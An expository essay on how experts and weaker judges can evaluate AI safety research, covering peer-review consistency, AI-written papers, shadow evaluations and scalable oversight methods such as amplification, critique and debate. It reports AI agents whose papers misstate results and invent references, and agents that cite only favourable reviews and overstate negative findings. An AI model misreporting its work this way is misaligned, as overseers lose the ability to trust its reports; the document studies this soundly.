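The last question is what the safety team should do with the probe, and the expert on probes may not be the best judge of that. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is a lie and that the probe is right 96% of the time on lies and honest replies alike. Out of 100,000 replies, it would flag 96 of the 100 lies and 3,996 honest replies, so only about 2% of the flagged replies would be lies. Someone who had run a medical screening programme would probably ask about this before a machine-learning researcher did. The probe might still be useful if the company could cheaply check about 4,000 flagged replies.

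### Contributory and interactional expertise

Few people have all this knowledge, so it matters how much of it a judge can learn without doing the research. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with practitioners without being able to do its work. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* compares interactional expertise to fluency in a language. Collins argues in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016) that people become experts by spending time in expert communities.

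He did so himself. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he attended nearly every conference and workshop held by physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He couldn't do the calculations or help build the apparatus, but he came to believe that someone like him could make reasonable technical judgements. He thinks peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are in a similar position.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of the idea. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read the unsigned answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose the other physicist's.

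A physicist set eight new questions for the second test in 2015. Specialists, other physicists, social scientists and Collins answered them, and several groups marked the answers out of 32.

| Who answered | Marks from 4 specialists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
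| 3 other physicists, same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The columns show more about judging than Collins's 25, which is the kind of result that becomes famous. The specialists clearly separated their colleagues from the outsiders, and so did Collins, but the two social scientists with no special knowledge gave every group between 17 and 20. The other physicists did poorly, which is also a warning about casual contact with a field. The best of them had learned about gravitational waves from seminars, popular articles, and papers they read for peer review and policy committees.

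The test is small, and writing answers that satisfy physicists isn't quite the same skill as finding a flaw in a paper. Collins also mistakenly thought the specialists had the physics wrong on why a detector should go underground, and he marked down their answers. His own explanation had been right about ten years earlier, but specialists had since changed their minds and he hadn't kept up. A judge of AI research might fall behind much sooner.

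Interactional expertise is probably enough to judge whether the probe paper is complete and whether its result is new, since both depend on knowing what people in the field do and talk about. Finding the leak in the code takes contributory expertise, though more in programming than in alignment. When judging the design, a fluent outsider who has heard researchers complain about probes that detect the prompt can ask whether this one does. Someone who builds probes is more likely to suspect a fault that nobody has complained about yet. The distinction between the two kinds of expertise helps less with the question about future models, because nobody has practised catching a highly capable model in lies it chose to tell.

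When Collins spent less time with the physicists, he also lost the ability to tell whose opinion to take seriously. In 1996 Joe Weber, whose earlier claims of detecting gravitational waves had been controversial, published a paper reporting new support for them. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber's reputation was so poor that his colleagues ignored a paper that looked respectable to outsiders. Reviewers of AI-written research can't easily rely on reputation in this way, because if one agent writes all the papers, its name doesn't help them sort the good ones from the bad.

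A larger test of specialised knowledge is GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts and published during the GPT-4 era. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average.

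GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a harder set of 198 questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had answered wrongly. Because the questions were selected this way, GPT-4's score is hard to compare with the human scores. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored PhD-level experts on Diamond, so the benchmark is now mainly useful as evidence of how little web search helped intelligent non-experts. Researchers have directly tested whether a capable model can help them more. Every GPQA question has a settled answer, unlike the question of whether to trust the probe.

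### Choosing between two experts

Suppose two specialists disagree about the probe paper, and the head of the safety team, who has never fitted a probe, has to decide between them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls this the novice/2-experts problem. In *Experts* (2001), he asks whether novices can have good reason to trust one expert over another while remaining novices. Much of what the experts say will be esoteric, meaning the novice can't tell whether it is true. Goldman considers five sources of evidence that might help.

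Even without understanding the details of a debate, a novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and take this as a sign that the first knows more. Goldman is wary of also trusting quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters can give them without knowing more. Performance in debate is an even weaker sign of knowledge when an AI writes the arguments, since training on human approval can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, as Wen and colleagues found.

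She can also ask other experts which side they take. The value of a second opinion depends on how it came about. Call the two reviewers *X* and *Y*. When *X* approves the paper, the novice should multiply the odds that it is sound by

P(*X* approves | sound) / P(*X* approves | flawed)

If *X* approves 80% of sound papers and 40% of flawed ones, the ratio is 2, and a paper that began with a 50% chance of being sound now has a 67% chance. When *Y* approves it too, she should multiply the odds again by

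P(*Y* approves | *X* approves, sound) / P(*Y* approves | *X* approves, flawed)

If *Y* has the same record and judges independently, this ratio is also 2, and the chance rises to 80%. If *Y* always copies *X*, both probabilities are 1, so the chance stays at 67%. It also stays at 67% if *Y* follows *X* only 70% of the time, provided that figure is the same for sound and flawed papers.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle doesn't hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic does hold when the probabilities are as stated, but it is hard to know whether they are. Goldman thinks people who work in the same field very often take their views from the same third party, which seems especially likely in a field as small as alignment.

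Credentials are the third source. They show that established experts consider somebody competent, so they are most informative where those experts agree on what competence involves. A doctorate in machine learning is decent evidence that its holder could find the leak, but much weaker evidence that they know what would count as a lie.

Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of new cancer drug studies in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can find out which of the two specialists works for the company that wants to release the model. She will have more trouble detecting a bias the whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding.

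Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence for non-experts deciding which experts to trust. Almost nobody today could check a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who is repeatedly right about such predictions has earned some trust, even from people who don't understand the method.

Alignment has few such records because many of its important claims concern systems that don't exist yet. In one example, Smith and colleagues warned in 2025 that role-play would make deception detectors hard to interpret, and von Klinski and colleagues say their experiments bear out some of those concerns. A laboratory could create more records by asking its reviewers to predict the result of every replication before running it. Those records would show whom to trust about replications, but they might not help much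 in deciding whom to trust about a model far more capable than any so far.

### When an expert's hunch deserves trust

Experts often judge a paper by feel, before they can say what is wrong with it. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuition of people such as fire commanders, expected to disagree about experts' hunches but found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting a hunch. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

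Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Political experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible.

People in most professions are good at some parts of their work and poor at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but poor at noticing signs of fraud. Alignment research seems to be a clear case. A researcher who suspects a data leak can rerun the experiment and find out the same day. After a few hundred such checks, that researcher's sense that a number looks too good deserves attention. The same researcher may feel equally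 sure that a probe will work on the next generation of models, but has never had feedback on that kind of judgement.

Feeling sure is a poor guide to being right. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, whatever its quality, so evidence that is both weak and repetitive tends to make people overconfident. Ten experiments that all use instructed lies could make a reviewer overconfident in this way.

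In some environments, people even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early-twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. A safety team could also learn the wrong lesson if it installs the probe and six months pass without an alarm. The reviewers who approved the probe will feel that they were right, but a probe that couldn't detect any chosen lie would also have raised no alarm.

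### Deep specialists or careful generalists?

Collins's marks and the GPQA scores favour specialists, because people outside a field struggled with its questions or couldn't tell good answers from bad. Kahneman and Klein also report some evidence that following a procedure helps. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from eleven personality-test scores, and a researcher built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the clinicians' own rules consistently. A generalist with a good checklist might have the same advantage over a specialist who relies on intuition. But research papers don't come with a fixed set of scores, so someone has to know what to put on the checklist.

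Funders of technical safety research use both kinds of judge. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, part of a £27 million effort. It assessed every one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 won funding. The institute's guidance for applicants lists eligibility and due-diligence checks before any review of quality. The UK government also appointed an expert advisory board that includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter and Shafi Goldwasser.

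Under the *Project review and selection process* (2024) of ARIA, a British research agency, outside experts score specific parts of a proposal but don't rank the applications against one another. A programme director reads their scores and recommendations, which ARIA describes as additional data points for the final decision. This uses specialists where they know most, but it relies on the director to notice problems that fall between the parts different reviewers score.

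Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, relies more on its own staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says the organisation is hiring senior generalists as well as grantmakers, and that most of the money donors hope to give is held up because only a tiny number of people can vet opportunities. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* invites junior grantmakers to help lead investigations of possible grants, and what they do depends partly on how technical they are. But *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* says the technical team isn't doing a particular kind of work, probably because it has too little capacity or lacks "the right expertise to tell good proposals from bad". If generalists with good procedures were enough, only capacity should matter.

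Grantmakers also look beyond the proposal. The questions quoted in *What's wrong with grantmaking* include how competent the applicant is, what the references look like and how strongly former colleagues endorse the applicant. The answers are the third kind of evidence on Goldman's list, and they require a human applicant with former colleagues.

A funder can also tolerate mistakes that a safety team can't, because it backs dozens of projects and expects some to fail, while the team has a single decision to make about whether to rely on the probe. The funders' practice is therefore better evidence about how to choose promising research than about how to check finished results.

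For finished results, it would be sensible for specialists to devise the tests and for generalists to make sure that every paper goes through them. It took experts to think of placing true and false answers after the same prompt, but a competent engineer could repeat the test on a new probe. This arrangement would miss flaws that nobody has yet devised a test for. On one model, a published probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues had designed to explain why probes fail, but its AUROC was only 0.17 when the true and false answers shared a prompt. The researchers concluded that probes probably also fail for reasons not yet found.

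## How well do experts judge research, including papers written by AI?

Conferences have measured how much the verdict on a paper depends on which experts review it. Leike took his 77% agreement rate from one of these measurements, but the full results are less reassuring than that figure.

### Two committees, the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit an experiment they ran as programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that went through both.

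The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment after annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, copied a random tenth of the papers and gave each copy its own reviewers and chairs, who didn't know that the other copy existed. The papers' authors knew about both copies and answered both sets of reviews. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%). One accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with only 99 in common. A second committee would therefore have rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers the first one accepted. The 2014 result was almost the same.

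A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. If both committees had chosen at random at the same acceptance rate, each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, but this slightly understates their disagreement because it counts as agreement the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

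Leike also cited 94% agreement about which papers to rate most highly. One side picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, with three in common. Two random selections of 3% of the papers would also match on about 94% of them, because both would leave out nearly every paper.

Beygelzimer and her colleagues asked the chairs responsible for the disputed papers what had happened and received answers about 99 of them. The chair called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and conceded that the other committee had been right in 7%. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted, including one it had singled out for special attention, had flaws that the conference judged fatal.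 In an ordinary year, their publication would have depended on which reviewers they got.

Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to estimate how much of the variation was personal opinion. They treated the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

score = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive, *b* is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and *ε* is the part of the reviewer's opinion of this paper that the others don't share. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once scores were corrected for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of their variation came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share. In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the first had accepted. Adding reviewers helped, but each one helped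 less than the one before.

Committees can agree and still choose badly, so Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often each paper had been cited seven years later. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, standard error 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. However, citations measure influence, and an influential paper can be wrong. Accepted papers also have similar scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect.

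We can learn little about the best reviewers from either experiment. Each compared whole committees, drawn in 2021 from more than 8,000 volunteers, so the results wouldn't reveal a reviewer who almost never missed a bad proof. If one reviewer spots a fatal flaw and the other two don't, the 2014 formula even counts the low score as noise, *ε*, along with the effects of bad moods and personal taste. A laboratory that picked its own reviewers might do far better than NeurIPS, but it would need some other way to identify good ones.

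Conference reviewers also judge whether a paper is original and interesting. A safety team deciding whether to use the lie-detecting probe can ignore much of that, so its reviewers might agree more often. But they would still have to catch the kind of flaw that one committee caught and another missed.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Running an experiment shows whether a forecast of its result was right, but peer reviewers' judgments have no comparable check. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They described each method without its results and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks.

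Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 pairs on topics they knew. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes per judgement. The majority was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues also counted only the most accurate researcher on each of the five topics, which raised the score to 60%. That figure is not evidence of skill, because they picked the best researchers using the same answers they then scored, and each topic had only about nine pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average.

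With so few pairs, the researchers' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-30s to the low 60s in percent. Nine minutes with a summary is also much less time than a researcher would spend before committing months to a project. But they were judging work in their own field, and two-thirds had published on the topic. On some pairs where the more mathematical method had lost, the mathematics often misled them.

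The team trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64%), compared with 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, so the 45 were probably harder than average. Models without this training did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports similar results for small trained models, which matched or beat much larger ones. Its experiments were too few to show whether the forecasts help in choosing ideas.

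The training may have given the model the practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein say a good hunch requires. It was trained on thousands of outcomes, while researchers seldom learn how the ideas they passed over would have turned out.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out 43 ideas from earlier work, 24 from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human researchers. Experts in the earlier work had rated the AI's ideas more highly than the humans' ideas. Each idea went at random to a researcher interested in its topic, who spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

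| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and the human ideas finished ahead, although with only 43 projects that final difference could be chance. The scores of the AI ideas also fell further than those of the human ideas, by much too large a margin to be chance. Scores before and after the projects were only weakly related in most cases, and the more exciting an AI idea had looked on paper, the less exciting reviewers tended to find the result.

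The experts' ratings of human ideas held up fairly well, but they overrated the AI's ideas on every measure. This may be because a person who writes a detailed, confident plan has usually thought about what could go wrong, so reviewers learn to trust such plans. They would then misjudge a system that can produce the same detail without having thought about the problems.

Some features of the experiment may have hurt the AI ideas. The researchers could adjust details such as datasets but could not change the central method, whereas people working on their own projects would repair or abandon a bad method. They also spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones. But experts can probably still misjudge a proposal in ways that only carrying it out reveals.

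### AI-written papers under review

Reviewers have more to go on when they judge a finished paper. The best-known test of AI-written papers seems at first to show that AI can already satisfy them. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with a research idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. With the organisers' permission, they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

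One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The team withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw any AI-written paper, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers fell short of the threshold.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so one success in three is below average for the workshop. The workshop had also asked for interesting negative results, which the successful paper reported. The team's own researchers thought that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard. People had picked out the most promising ideas, experiments and manuscripts at each stage, and the three papers came from a pool of 256 candidates, according to Wen and colleagues' forecasting study.

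Even without a large pool, at least one of three papers is fairly likely to be accepted. If each had only a 30% chance, this would happen 66% of the time.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that developers can exploit this. Generating papers is cheap, so a company can submit many, announce the ones that conferences accept and say nothing about the rest. The paper's survey of the field includes a more impressive acceptance, at the main ACL conference in 2025, for a paper by a system called Zochi. Zochi's developer, Intology, reported the acceptance, and people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

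*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the selection problem by counting every paper its agents wrote. Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, from operating systems to computer vision. The 117 papers cost about $9 each.

An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers about the same as human submissions to ICLR. The papers had no blind human review, but two of the study's authors then checked each one against the agent's code and result files and reached a different assessment.

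| Agent | Papers whose reported results did not match the files | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% |

A reader who has only the manuscript can look up a reference but cannot tell when a number differs from the one in the results file. Anyone with the file can find the mismatch in minutes, without much expertise. Codex had the cleanest record, but its experiments were often too small to support a conclusion, and recognising that requires some knowledge of the subject. Other papers left out parts of the experiment the agent had planned.

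Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference, but they knew the papers were written by AI and had deliberately focused on integrity rather than novelty. NeurIPS committees often disagree, so a few of the better papers might well have been accepted somewhere.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who knew the subject too well to be impressed by a polished manuscript. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an AI agent tries to answer the main research question of a good paper that has not yet been made public. The paper's authors then grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

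The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper examines whether researchers can break a language model's persona down into separate traits, then measure and control each one by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design an alarm for this that works before anyone knows the right answers for the new data.

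Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, using a general-purpose agent program called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, plus computing credit, a virtual machine and full access to the web. The team extended the deadline from five days to six after both agents handed in drafts that their own reviews still rated "Weak Reject". The team also stepped in twice more, once to fix a software bug and once to ask for a rewrite because the first versions were inscrutable.

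| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before seeing any results, the team had asked twelve collaborators for predictions, and most expected at least one agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. Apart from the OpenClaw bug, that didn't happen. The literature reviews impressed both graders, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that an agent would earn at least a weak accept was 30%, so the rejections surprised them less.

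Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented the weak negative results as findings. They were also uncreative when a design had problems, and tended to narrow the claim or add a caveat where a person might have redesigned the experiment.

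The agents rarely backtracked from dead ends. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never resumed the search and wrote a paper arguing that what it had failed to find could not exist. The agents also managed their resources poorly. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. Both agents also drifted from their instructions. Their papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have meant rejection without review at NeurIPS.

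At any point, each of the two agents could get reviews of its paper from outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF. The subagents never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. They raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, including hand-picked traits, a possibly circular measure and a conclusion too broad for the tests behind it. But the agents gave these objections about the same weight as the dozens of minor complaints that came with them. One outside tool gave more favorable reviews than the others, and both agents cited its praise in their final reports.

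These results don't yet show that AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, to check whether Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw had caused the earlier failures. The new agent found a real dataset in which conditions had changed over time, whereas the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments or writing. The team saw nearly all the same failures, though this is based on its own reading because it reports no grade from the TabPFN authors for this run.

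### What months on a question let a grader see

Some of what the graders noticed in their published reviews would have escaped most referees. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, recognised that the alarm it recommended was one of two methods other researchers had already published, but he couldn't tell which because the main text and the appendix described different procedures. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public. Beating that version would prove little if it was worse than the original.

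Nguyen agreed with part of the negative result, because he knew from his own work that the internal signals the agent had tried don't help. But he objected when the agent concluded from a few failed signals that no internal signal could work, which he called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". A reviewer without his experience might have doubted the result for the signals tested or accepted the claim about all internal signals.

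David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, noticed that the agent had trained models on text full of words typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting such words. The score could therefore rise even if the model had learned only vocabulary. A careful outsider might have caught that too, but interpreting the agent's failure to produce certain kinds of misbehaviour took more specialised knowledge. Africa knew that these effects are difficult to produce even under good conditions, and attributed the failure largely to the agent's small, home-made datasets. A newcomer could have read it as a discovery about language models.

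That skill matters a great deal for safety research, where the reassuring result is often that tests found no problem. If the paper on the lie-detecting probe reported that a model never lied in a thousand tests, someone who had tried to make models lie would know whether those tests should have produced any lies.

Knowing a question well can also bias a grader. Nguyen and Africa knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already chosen a different way to answer the question. In a side comment that he said he wouldn't put in a real review, Africa added that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", though the agent had never seen that paper. Both men are co-authors of the study, and one member of its core team helped write the original TabPFN paper. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway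 superintelligence.

The graders did not see a paper that a person had written on the same question in six days, so the grades don't show how far the agents fell below a human under the same limits. Still, bias alone probably doesn't explain these rejections, because the agents' own reviewers had no rival approach to defend and didn't recommend acceptance either. The team has published both reviews and the Personas agent's paper and logs, so other specialists can judge the work themselves. The TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs remain private because the original paper is not yet public.

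Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research, and both came from a demanding conference. The team plans to run a larger set of papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. It could not previously test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic deliberately limits what the model can do in frontier AI research. So far, the evidence covers two graded papers from Opus 4.8 and one ungraded run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

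Both graded papers were also easy to reject, so grading them didn't test whether Nguyen or Africa would notice a single hidden mistake in an otherwise good paper. Catching such a mistake is the harder problem for a laboratory whose agents have learned what reviewers like.

Judging research this well takes a lot of time. Reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues spent about 50 minutes on each paper, while Kirgis and colleagues say that grading in this depth takes days. The graders had also already spent months on the question. A laboratory could not check all its agents' work this way, because a human team would have to answer every question first, which would leave little need for the agents.

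A laboratory could check a sample of an AI agent's papers. Whenever a human team was about to finish a study, the laboratory could give the same question to the agent and ask the team to grade the result. Over time, the laboratory would learn how often the agent was wrong and how often quicker reviewers had missed its errors. Carlsmith's proposal to learn from questions that people can evaluate depends on results like these. They would accumulate slowly, because each graded paper would require a human research project. Even if one in seven of the agent's papers were flawed, a sample of twenty would contain no flawed papers about one time in twenty.

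## How could a weaker judge supervise a stronger system?

Specialists can't grade every AI-written paper in that much depth, so most proposals for scalable oversight use AI systems to help a less expert judge. The systems split a hard judgement into easier ones, assist with the evaluation, or look for mistakes. Weak-to-strong supervision instead trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, in the hope that the model will do better than the labels. Researchers designed these methods mainly for training AI systems, but a safety team could also use most of them to judge a finished paper.

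### Dividing the work and assisting the judge

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. It repeats four steps:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
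4. The training process teaches the model to give that final answer in one step, which is often called distillation.

If *H* is the person and *X*ₙ is the model after *n* rounds, the next model imitates the person and the copies working together:

*X*ₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify(*H*, *X*ₙ)

At first the model answers at random and is little help, so it learns to copy the few simple answers that the person can give alone. The person can then use the model's answers to work out slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer these too. If all goes well, the final model approximates the conclusions that an enormous team of copies of that person would reach.

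The head of a safety team might split the decision about the lie-detecting probe into whether the code matches the paper, whether the test questions overlap with the training questions, and what else could explain the 96%. But if the head doesn't think to ask about overlap, no copy of the model will look for it. The head must also know how to combine the answers, which is difficult when several depend on the same evidence.

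The key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues think this is likely, because organisations often outperform individuals and because even a small improvement gives the next model something to learn. Their experiments didn't test this assumption, because a hand-written program did the decomposing in place of a person. On five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, the models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. The program supplied only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per problem, compared with tens of millions of labelled examples. The researchers say the results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

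Errors can also accumulate. If an answer needs five correct subanswers and each is right 98% of the time, independently, the answer is right about 90% of the time. If another question needs five such answers, its answer is right only about 60% of the time, unless somebody catches the earlier mistakes.

Recursive reward modelling keeps the person as the evaluator. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training agents on a learned model of the user's feedback, as RLHF does. The recursive version first trains helpers on tasks the user can evaluate alone, then uses them to help the user evaluate a harder task. To train an agent that writes research papers, for example, a laboratory might first train one helper to find duplicated data and another to summarise experiment logs. People would check the helpers' work directly, then evaluate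 the papers with their help. This works only if evaluating each task, with the work divided among helpers, is easier than doing the task. If a helper misses a certain type of duplicate, the paper-writing agent will also learn that such duplicates are acceptable.

Christiano suggested a simpler kind of help in his exchange with Wentworth: critique, where a model points to possible flaws and the judge only has to decide whether they are real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that people who saw a model's critiques of an answer found more flaws, including serious ones. The model had learned from data from the same pool of people, so it may have been best at finding the kinds of flaws they already recognised.

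Critiques can be wrong too. A critic might describe a harmless choice in the probe's code as a fatal error, and a judge who doesn't know the code might believe the critic. The judge would then need someone to criticise the critique, and perhaps someone else to criticise that. Debate turns this exchange of critiques into a game.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game for two AI debaters and a human judge. Both debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Neither debater has to defend a false answer, and both may give the same one.

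"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after any of these statements might have felt just as confident as at the end. The debate should stop only when neither debater thinks another statement would change the judge's mind.

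Each debater picks the strongest point against what the other has just said, so the debate follows one line of argument out of all the possible ones, and the debaters don't have to list everything relevant about Alaska and Bali. The judge should therefore let a debater win by refuting one of the opponent's points, even without answering the others.

The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent can bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one part that fails. Suppose two debaters can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge can't. The honest debater says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims the animal is a dog, says it is a blade of grass. But then there should also be green above or below the rectangle, so the liar has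 to invent something else. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it to the judge.

### What debate can do in theory

To test what a limited judge could decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. The debaters may have unlimited computing power. Which questions the judge can decide then depends on how many statements the debaters make.

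| What the judge hears | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | *H*(*q*) accepts | P |
| One argument | ∃*x*: *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts | NP |
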